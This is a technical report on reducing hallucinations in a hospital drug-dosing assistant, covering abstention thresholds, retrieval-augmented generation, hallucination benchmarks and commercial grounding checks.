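The better a detector ranks answers, the fewer right answers a system has to withhold to stop the wrong ones. The table applies a detector with an AUROC of 0.79, Farquhar and colleagues' average, to the hospital's 860 right and 100 wrong answers. The figures are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow separate bell curves of equal width. Coverage is the share of all 1,000 questions that the assistant answers, and the residual error rate is the share of delivered answers that are wrong.

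| Right answers withheld | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Coverage | Residual error rate | Right answers lost per further error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 100 | 96% | 10.4% | – |
| 5% | 817 | 69 | 89% | 7.8% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 774 | 56 | 83% | 6.7% | about 3 |
| 20% | 688 | 38 | 73% | 5.2% | about 5 |
| 40% | 516 | 19 | 54% | 3.6% | about 9 |

The hospital can stop the first errors by withholding few right answers, but it must withhold more for each later error it stops. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the hospital should withhold about 10% of its right answers and stop there. If it does nineteen times as much harm, even the setting in the last row is worthwhile, though staff would get no answer to nearly half their questions and would still receive 19 wrong answers a month.

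Experiments show the same trade-off. In the VeriFY comparison, declining whenever samples disagreed removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, but also more than a quarter of its right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a version that takes less compute on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers from all four models.

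### Do models decline when asked?

Telling a model to decline when unsure costs almost nothing, but the results vary widely, as the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience showed.

When Kim and colleagues also instructed the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of wrong answers that persisted through every rewording without any sign of doubt fell from 36% to 4%. But an error left this group if the model expressed doubt even once across all the wordings and settings, so the drop doesn't mean that the model would reliably decline when a nurse asks once. The instruction made no real difference to the share of errors that some rewording could correct.

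GPT-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer SimpleQA questions but still fell far short of a strict threshold. Only 46% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would have scored $22 - 3 \times 26 = -56$ per 100 questions, while a model that declined every question would have scored 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because standard SimpleQA questions don't mention a penalty. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule with each question, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, which suggests that it can adjust how often it guesses.

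A builder can test whether a stated confidence threshold works by asking the model the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and counting the right, wrong and declined answers at each. As the threshold rises, the model should decline more often, and a larger share of its remaining answers should be right. If it declines more often but that share doesn't rise, the model isn't declining the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and the system needs an outside signal, such as sampling, to decide when to decline.

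### Will people use a system that declines?

People may abandon a tool that keeps declining to answer, perhaps for a public chatbot without access to the hospital's guidelines. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point when they write that lower accuracy "impedes adoption", but their evidence is about the scores people use to choose models, not how staff behave once they have one.

The objection is strongest against a single strict threshold for every question. The hospital can keep most of the coverage by setting a high threshold for doses and a low one for questions where a mistake is harmless. The assistant can also do something more useful than decline outright, such as leaving out doubtful details or asking a clarifying question, both of which Kalai and colleagues mention. It could ask whether the patient has poor kidney function, or give the nurse the right guideline page without stating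 a dose.

A more useful refusal also raises the threshold. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues rewrite their rule so that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and declining $t$. A model should still answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. If a bare "I don't know" is worth nothing to the nurse and a wrong answer does no harm, the assistant may as well guess. If handing over the right page is worth three quarters of a right answer, because the nurse can find the dose on it in half a minute, the assistant should do that whenever it is less than 75% sure of its answer.

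## Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt. The builder's choices at each step affect how often the answers are wrong. For example, an assistant can't give a nurse the right guideline page if it fails to find that page.

### From guideline to answer

The hospital runs the first two steps once and repeats them when a guideline changes. The other four run for every question.

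1. **Split.** Software cuts the guidelines into passages, often of a few hundred words each.
2. **Index.** An embedding model, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, computes such a list for each passage. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Many systems also keep an ordinary keyword index, which is better at finding exact drug names and codes.
3. **Retrieve.** The embedding model does the same for the question, and software picks the passages with the most similar lists. In a conversation, the system first has to rewrite a follow-up such as "And if her kidneys are failing?" as a complete question, because the follow-up doesn't name the drug.
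4. **Rank.** A second model, called a reranker, reads the question together with each of the top 20 or so passages and puts them in a better order. It is too slow to run on the whole collection.
5. **Prompt.** The system sends the model the question, the best few passages with a number for each, and instructions on how to use them.
6. **Answer.** The model writes its reply and gives the number of the passage that supports each claim. The software turns the numbers into links.

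The usual measure of similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the question's list $q$ and the passage's list $d$:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the question about kidney patients has the list (3, 4), the page on adults with poor kidney function has (4, 3), and the children's page has (5, 12). The adult page scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the children's page scores 63/65, or 0.97. Both pages score highly because both are about doses of tarvedine, but the formula doesn't account for which one applies to this patient. Filtering pages by the patient's age group before the search would be a better safeguard than using a better embedding model.

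Passage size matters because a short passage can leave out context the reader needs. Suppose the heading "Adults with poor kidney function" stands four paragraphs above the sentence "Give 20 mg twice a day". If the software splits the document between them, the search can return the dose without the heading that shows whom it is for. Longer passages keep the two together but bring in more irrelevant text. A common compromise is to let neighbouring passages overlap and to copy the document's title, section heading and date into each one.

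Sending the model more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them. Suppose the right passage comes first for 80% of the hospital's 950 answerable questions, in the first five for 95% and in the first twenty for 98%. Each month, the model would then lack the right passage for 190 questions if the system sends one passage, about 48 if it sends five, and 19 if it sends twenty. But twenty passages also put many other doses in the prompt, and models tend to fabricate more as the text gets longer. Five well-ranked passages are a sensible starting point for questions like these.

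A developer can also tell the model to quote the sentence it relies on before it answers. Once the model has written "20 mg twice a day", it is more likely to repeat that dose than to give another. The software can then search the retrieved passage for the exact quotation and reject the answer if the quotation is missing. This check doesn't need a second model, but it would still accept a genuine quotation from the wrong page, such as a children's dose when the question is about an adult.

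The instructions should also say what to do when the passages don't contain the answer. Models differ in how often they invent one. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani tested them with 204 questions about a figure that was missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 81.4% of the time. If those rates held for the hospital's 50 unanswerable questions a month, GPT-5.5 would invent about one answer and Opus 4.8 about nine. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but in an "agentic" set-up, which presumably let it search the document with tools, so its score isn't directly comparable.

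### Searching the web

With live web search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Search engines usually return a short extract from each page. Fan and colleagues point out that these extracts can miss evidence in tables, in footnotes or further down the page. An extract might include "40 mg twice a day" but omit the next line, which halves the dose for kidney patients. The system should open the full page before the model answers.

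Some questions need several searches. To answer one question in the FACTS benchmarks, a model has to identify a drug from its database number, then look up the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave it a special designation for rare-disease drugs. If the model identifies the wrong drug, the second search can return a genuine record whose date is wrong for the question.

Cheng and colleagues put 1,884 questions of this kind to 15 models and gave each model the same search engine. They left out any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so the error rates are higher than they would be on routine questions.

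| Model | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Declined | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% | 3.2 |

GPT-5 mini's accuracy was only 3 points higher than GPT-4.1's, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. The choice between Gemini 3 Pro, the top model, and Claude 4.5 Opus is closer, with Gemini better unless a wrong answer does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Searching more often doesn't guarantee a better result. Grok 4 Fast searched the most, 4.7 times per question, and got 67.3% right.

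These scores date from December 2025. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search test with 85.6%, just under two points above Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

With web search, the hospital also loses control over the sources, because it can correct its own guideline but not the many web pages that may still give an old dose. For dosing questions, it should restrict the search to its own documents and perhaps a short list of official sites.

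### Where retrieval goes wrong

The same wrong dose can come from several faults, and each needs a different repair.

| Failure | What the nurse receives | How it shows in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing relevant | A needless refusal, or a dose linked to a page on something else | No retrieved passage contains the answer, although the guidelines do |
| The search finds the wrong page or an outdated one | A dose that matches its citation | The page's patient group or date doesn't fit the question |
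| The model misreads the right passage | The ordinary adult dose for a kidney patient | The passage gives 20 mg and the answer gives 40 mg |
| The model cites a real source for something it doesn't say | A working link to a genuine page | The statement isn't on that page |
| The model adds parametric knowledge | Extra advice, which may be true | No passage contains the advice, and the model still gives it when the passages are removed |

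The second failure is the hardest to notice, because the answer matches the citation. The fourth is also easy to miss. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, and states that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but under the paper's criteria, answers must not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper was real would accept the claim.

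To check whether the search caused a wrong answer, the builder can put the right page into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer is now right, the search was at fault, and a better model would not have helped much. If the answer is still wrong, the next things to check are the instructions and the model.

The second test detects answers that come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. The builder changes the adult dose from 40 mg to 45 mg in a test copy of the guidelines. If the assistant still answers 40 mg, it is relying on that knowledge rather than on the retrieved text. This is harmless as long as the two agree, but the assistant may ignore the next revision of the guidelines.

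### Passages that almost answer the question

A retrieved passage can be on the right subject and still not contain the answer. Suppose the search returns this: "The usual adult dose of tarvedine is 40 mg twice a day. Reduce the dose in patients with poor kidney function." The reduced dose is in a table on another page. The assistant should reply that it can't find the reduced dose, but it may well write "20 mg" or "30 mg", because either would fit the text.

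Joren and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 and called it insufficient context. A partly relevant passage can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it should have declined. This is hard for a builder to notice, because searches are usually judged by whether they return relevant passages, and this one did. The logs would show a high similarity score, the correct drug name and the correct patient group.

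One remedy is to add a separate step before the answer, in which a model judges whether the passages contain everything the question asks for. This check also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects the passages for 5% of the 950 answerable questions, staff get about 48 needless refusals a month. Even if it caught all 50 unanswerable questions, it would prevent only about nine invented doses, at Opus 4.8's rate. At these rates, the check is worthwhile only if an invented dose does more than about five times as much harm as a needless refusal.

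The hospital can improve on that by having the system search again after a rejection instead of refusing to answer. Fan and colleagues built a judge model that checks whether the evidence so far is enough to settle a claim. If it isn't, the model rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times. In the tarvedine example, a second search for "tarvedine kidney dose table" might find the missing figure.

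### Staying within a document

The Grounding test in the FACTS benchmarks measures how well a model answers once the search has found the right text. It gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from a field such as medicine, law or finance, and instructs it to answer only from that document. An answer fails if the document does not support even one of its claims. It also fails if it avoids the question, because a model could otherwise score well with vague replies like "The company faced challenges", which almost any document about a bad quarter would support.

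Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models in Cheng and colleagues' paper, with 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%, although it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points on the search test. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, down from GPT-5's 69.6%. A newer model can be worse at keeping to the text, so a hospital that upgrades its assistant's model has to rerun its own test. The Aggregate Digest reports that GPT-5.2 led in March 2026, with 76.2%.

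Part of the shortfall in a score of 76% comes from grading errors rather than unsupported claims in the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each grade every answer, and the score is their average. Cheng and colleagues compared these grades with human ratings of 320 answers. The published figures imply that people rated 68 of the answers ungrounded and 252 grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly flagged 33 of the 68 and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252. GPT-5 correctly flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 69.

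If the judges treat other models' answers the same way, a model that always stuck to the document would score only about 78%. GPT-5.2 may be close to the highest score these judges can give. The judges also miss many real errors, which makes it harder to tell a very good model from a fairly good one. But differences as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are still informative.

A third FACTS test measures models' memory, and a fourth measures how well they answer questions about images, including charts and graphs. No model got more than 46.9% right on the image test, so a hospital whose dosing tables exist only as scanned pictures should have them typed out before it builds an index. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the questions in the four tests. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the official tests and keeps the remaining questions private, which makes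 it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

### Three turns with citations

Language models that can search the web make few errors on short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% right on SimpleQA, and its score can't go much higher because an estimated 3% of the test's reference answers are faulty. Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 to test the longer, more detailed answers that people ask for at work.

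The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. Half the questions on research come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with between 5 and 30. Another model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so the tested model answers three times. Except in coding, each question includes an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

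A judge model takes up to five claims from each answer, finds the source cited for each and reads the relevant parts. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. In coding, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The published rates are based on 100 opening questions in each field, to save money, except in coding, where they are based on all 200.

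| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut the average hallucination rate by half for Opus and by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the benefit came in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse in law and Opus in coding, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

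The rates are high partly because the test is strict. A true statement about a guideline counts as a hallucination if the cited guideline doesn't contain it. The 85.6% therefore measures how often Opus, without search, failed to name a source that fully backed what it had written, not how often it was wrong about medicine.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was faulty. Subtracting that rate from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them.

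| Out of 100 claims on research questions | Faulty reference | Real source, no full support (calculated) | Supported (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search removed about four fifths of the faulty references from both models. It halved the number of misreported sources for Opus but barely changed it for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues count unsupported content whether or not the reference is sound. By that measure, search reduced unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

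The two models may differ because Claude more often cited encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers, including the PDFs that the models couldn't open. A hospital that loads the full text of its guidelines into its own index avoids this problem, so it should expect a lower rate of unsupported claims than GPT-5.2-thinking's.

The judge is reliable enough for differences of this size, but a gap of two or three points between models means little. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, the judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The two people agreed on 92.5% of content.

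Reasoning before answering helped some models and not others. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on the legal questions, without search. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, then rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Across all four fields, DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had similar rates, at 76.8% and 75.8%.

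More effort also made the answers longer. Opus cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. The judge takes at most five claims from each answer, so the measured error rate doesn't account for length. A longer answer with the same rate contains more false claims in total. The hospital should probably ask for short answers before it pays for more reasoning.

In law, research and medicine, the rate rose from the first answer to the third, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models repeating their own earlier mistakes. In coding the rate fell, perhaps because the questions narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function". The hospital's assistant should therefore run a new search for each follow-up question rather than rely on the passages and answers already in the conversation.

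Newer models have since replaced both models in these tables. The newer models probably have lower rates, since GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without reasoning or search, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### An answer that staff can check

With RAG, a nurse who doubts a dose can open the retrieved passage and check the answer against it, instead of looking the dose up from scratch. This arguably matters more to the hospital than the lower error rate, because it lets a person catch misreadings that remain in the system's answers.

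The usefulness of a source link depends on how long it takes to check the answer. If each link opens a 40-page PDF at the first page, finding the dose might take three minutes, which adds up to 50 hours a month for 1,000 answers. Few nurses on a busy ward would make that check. If the link opens the page with the supporting sentence highlighted, the check might take 20 seconds, or less than six hours a month in total.

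A citation can also make staff less careful, because a dose with a link looks more trustworthy. Yet in nearly half of its research claims, GPT-5.2-thinking cited a real source that didn't fully support the claim. The assistant should therefore show the supporting sentence next to the dose, along with the page's date and patient group. A nurse could then see, without opening the link, that a dose given for a 70-year-old came from a page about children aged 6 to 12.

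## Checking the finished answer against its sources

A nurse can check a dose against the source sentence shown next to it. A grounding check automates that comparison before the nurse sees the answer, so the system can withhold or change an answer the source doesn't support.

### From draft to verdict

Suppose the assistant drafts this reply: "Adults with poor kidney function take 20 mg of tarvedine twice a day. They should take it with food. Nobody should take more than 120 mg in a day." The guidelines don't mention food.

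1. **Split.** Software cuts the draft into claims, here one per sentence, and replaces "They" with "Adults with poor kidney function".
2. **Pair.** For each claim, it finds the source passages most likely to settle the matter.
3. **Score.** A model reads the claim with its passages and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well they support it. The three claims might score 0.98, 0.03 and 0.97.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** At a threshold of 0.7, the claim about food fails.
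5. **Act.** The system blocks the answer, deletes or rewrites the failed claim, or shows the answer with that claim marked.

Either an entailment model or a general language model can do the scoring. An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Microsoft built its detector as an entailment model because a general language model, when asked whether an answer was grounded, had missed too many unsupported claims.

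Other systems do use a general model as the judge. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whether the source supported each claim and computed

$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.75. The score isn't a calibrated probability, so claims that score 0.75 may be right much more or less often than 75% of the time.

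Many tools then combine the claim scores into one number for the whole answer, which can hide a dangerous claim. The three scores above average 0.66, so the answer fails. Adding two more sound sentences that score 0.98 each raises the average to 0.79, so the answer passes with the same unsupported advice in it. The hospital should apply its threshold to the lowest score instead.

*GSAR* (2026) raises the related objection that existing tools give a claim backed by general domain knowledge as much weight as one backed by a verified value.

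### The main services

Microsoft sells groundedness detection as part of Azure AI Content Safety. The developer sends the answer, the source text and the question, if there is one, and chooses a medical or generic setting. A fast mode returns only a verdict, and a slower one also explains what is wrong. An optional feature returns a corrected version of the text. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a draft gives the latest product as "SuperWidget v2.1", the source has v2.2, and the service changes the draft to match.

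The service supports only English but doesn't reject text in other languages, so a hospital that sent it Spanish answers would get verdicts with no warning that they might be poor. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists the feature as a preview, meaning an unfinished release. Microsoft still advertises both detection and correction.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers two checks in Bedrock Guardrails. The first, contextual grounding, takes the source, the question and the answer, and returns one score for grounding and another for relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but fails on relevance. The developer sets a threshold for each score and chooses whether the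 service blocks answers that fail or only reports them.

Contextual grounding comes in two versions. Classic supports English, French and Spanish, and lowers an answer's score even for reasonable inferences or conversational phrasing. Standard doesn't penalize either and supports a separate list of languages. The same answer can therefore get different scores in the two versions. If a developer updates a Standard guardrail without specifying the version, it resets to Classic, and the threshold chosen for Standard would then apply to Classic scores.

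The second check, Automated Reasoning, translates a document's rules into formal logic, then tests whether an answer contradicts those rules. It might extract from the hospital's guidelines the rule that an adult with poor kidney function takes 20 mg. It could then prove that an answer of 40 mg for such a patient breaks the rule. It can also flag an answer that holds only under an unstated assumption, such as normal kidney function.

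Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning check reports its findings but leaves the developer to decide whether to block an answer. It works only in US English, and its proofs cover only what the rules describe. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a student's plan to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note might pass if no rule covers fake notes. A language model must also translate the answer into logic before the check can run, and it can mistranslate.

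AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is the vendor's own best case, and readers can't tell from it how many wrong answers get through.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that checks an answer against a list of passages, called facts. It returns an overall score, the passages that support each claim and, if the developer asks, a score for each claim. Google says this takes less than half a second. The tool treats each sentence as one claim, which fails if any part of it is unsupported. For example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", written about the film *Titanic*, gets no citation because Pitt was not in the film, although Winslet was.

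Developers can label each passage with details such as a title or an author. The hospital could use these labels to keep "adults with poor kidney function" attached to the dose. The citations also need testing. In one of the documentation's examples, the check links "It was released in 1997" to a passage with no release date, although the date is in the other passage. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but a nurse who followed such a link would find nothing to support a correct answer.

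In April 2026, Google renamed the product that includes the check to Agent Search. Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes* up to August do not mention the check being withdrawn.

Vectara, a search company, offers the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which compares a generated summary with the search results behind it. It returns one score for the whole summary and doesn't identify which sentence is at fault. Version 2.3, described in Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, supports 11 languages. Vectara describes the score as calibrated, so 0.95 means a 95% chance that the summary contains no hallucination. It suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold, but an answer that scored 0.55 would then pass with a 45% chance of containing a hallucination, which is far too high for answers about drug doses.

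| Service | Accepts | Returns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft groundedness detection | 55,000 characters of sources, 7,500 of text and question | Verdict, optional reasons and corrected text | Preview |
| Amazon contextual grounding | 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question, 5,000 of answer | Grounding and relevance scores | Available |
| Amazon Automated Reasoning | A rule document of up to 50,000 characters, then each answer | Findings, with the rules behind them | Available |
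| Google check grounding | 200 passages of 10,000 characters each, an answer of 4,096 tokens | Overall score, citations, optional claim scores | Available |
| Vectara HHEM 2.3 | A summary and its search results | One score | Available |

### How well detectors work

Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't state a recall or false-alarm rate in the documentation for these grounding checks. Published tests of other detectors give a rough idea of what to expect.

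*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test set. It contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models, which answered questions, summarised news and described businesses from supplied text. Paid annotators marked every unsupported phrase. In one example, the source gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as a good time for a 3D ultrasound and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The model's answer uses only numbers from the source, but wrongly gives 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures.

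Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a detector on this set and tested it on 2,700 other responses. It flagged 740 of the 943 that contained a hallucination, a recall of 78.5%. It also flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. These results come from the best of five training runs. Another of the five failed to produce usable output. One of five runs for a smaller model also failed, returning empty text on every example the researchers inspected. Empty output can be mistaken for a finding of no errors, so the hospital should test its check every day with a known bad answer.

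Their Qwen judge then checked the flagged responses claim by claim. Raising its threshold caught few extra errors and caused many more false alarms:

| Threshold | Unsupported claims flagged | Sound claims wrongly flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 39% |

A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. At 0.50, the judge flagged 34% of the claims in summaries but 50% of those in answers to questions.

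Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the human annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) relabelled RAGTruth and found unsupported text in 676 responses that previously had no marks. Of all the newly marked phrases, 39% were generalisations that went further than the source, 25% were errors in numbers or logic, and 18% presented an inference as a fact. An example of the first kind, which is easy to miss, would be a hospital answer that changed "adults take 40 mg" to "patients take 40 mg".

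Detectors do much worse on difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed and had experts label them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's recall and the share of sound answers it passes. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 57.7%, and HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%. Choosing cases on which detectors disagree makes low scores almost inevitable, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara, so the study is not fully independent, although Vectara's own detector, HHEM-2.1, also scored poorly.

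Giving the judge labelled examples seems to help a lot. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), judges shown human-labelled hallucinations scored up to 84.0% on FaithBench. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, compared with 56.3% in the original test without examples. The hospital could give its judge the answers its pharmacists have already labelled.

LLM-AggreFact is a broader benchmark, a collection of test sets that includes RAGTruth. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports average balanced accuracies on it of 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised detector, and 75.9% for GPT-4o, so this job doesn't require a large general model. The downloadable versions of HHEM are also small. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that HHEM takes about 1.5 seconds to check 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor, but that its weakness is low recall.

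### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose better retrieval has cut the assistant's hallucination rate to 5%, and the hospital runs 10,000 answers through a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured similar rates. The detector catches 400 of the 500 hallucinated answers and misses 100. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 sound answers. Only 30% of the 1,350 flagged answers are therefore hallucinated, as are 1.2% of the 8,650 answers without a flag.

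With an error rate $r$, recall $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}.$$

The same detector looks very different at other error rates:

| Answers that are hallucinated | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 81% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

The first row matches RAGTruth's test responses, 35% of which contained a hallucination. A vendor quoting results from such a test would tell a hospital that 81% of flags are correct, when only 30% of the flags the hospital sees would be.

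If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each flag, 1,350 flags take 45 hours and lead to 400 corrections. That may be time well spent if the answers are about doses. But a pharmacist who finds nothing wrong with seven out of ten flagged answers may start to approve them without looking. If the system blocks flagged answers instead, staff lose more than two correct answers for every wrong one it stops.

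Reducing false alarms makes the flags more trustworthy than raising recall does. Raising recall to 95% would make 33% of flags right, while keeping it at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would make 68% right. A vendor's demonstration that its tool catches every planted error tests only recall, so the hospital should also run the tool on a few hundred answers that its pharmacists have approved and count the flags.

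### When the system rewrites the answer

Automatic correction avoids the need to review or block answers. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the company's version. When the detector finds an ungrounded sentence, it sends a new request to a language model, which rewrites the sentence to match the source. If the sentence is unrelated to the source, the system may delete it instead.

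Correcting an answer can introduce a new error. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%", omits the date, so a user who reads it two years later gets an old rate presented as the current one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft promises a closer match with the documents but not perfect results.

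Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair the 916 responses their detector flagged. The first deleted each unsupported claim. The second replaced it with a sentence from the source where one fitted, and the third had a model rewrite it. Rewrites had to pass a second check for names, dates and numbers missing from the source, and only 913 of 1,686 did. If a replacement or rewrite failed, the system used a simpler repair instead. The last column gives the verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B, which comes from a different family than the model that chose the claims to repair.

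| Repair | Claims kept | Responses still judged to contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion looks best partly because a shorter answer contains less that could be wrong, and a system that deleted everything would score 0%. The percentages are also rough. Llama passed only 22% of the responses that people had marked as clean, and a third judge from another model family put the figure after rewriting at 97.7%. But all three judges ranked the repairs in the same order.

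Some repairs made no sense. The system replaced one unsupported claim, that a restaurant's ambiance was "classy and casual", with a source sentence about a scattered and overwhelming menu. A second grounding check would have passed the new sentence because it came from the source.

The system also edited 83.5% of the flagged responses that people had marked as clean. If that rate held for the hospital's 950 false alarms, automatic repair would alter about 790 sound answers while trying to fix 400 bad ones. Some edits would be harmless, but others could be dangerous. For example, an answer might read, "Adults take 40 mg twice a day. Halve this if kidney function is poor." If the system wrongly flags and deletes the second sentence, a kidney patient may get twice the right dose. A pharmacist should decide what happens to flagged claims about doses.

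### What a grounding check misses

A grounding check measures whether an answer agrees with its source, so if the source gives an outdated maximum dose of 120 mg, an answer that repeats it passes. Microsoft therefore tells its customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, particularly in healthcare.

The check will also repeat the search's mistakes if it receives the same passages as the model. It can do better by running its own search. The document-based methods in Su and colleagues' tests found their own evidence for each answer. In the hospital, a second search might find the adult page and show that the answer gave a children's dose.

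Extra source text can let errors through, however. Amazon's contextual grounding check evaluates all the sources it receives together, so an answer that gives an adult the children's dose could pass if the sources include the children's page. The hospital should send only the passages that apply to the patient.

Omissions are harder to detect. The sources fully support "Adults take 40 mg of tarvedine twice a day", but it's the wrong answer for a nurse whose patient has failing kidneys. Splitting the answer into claims doesn't help, because the missing sentence is not among them. Amazon's relevance score may not help either, since the service treats a whole response as relevant if any part is. Automated Reasoning can flag a missing condition only if someone has written that condition into the rules.

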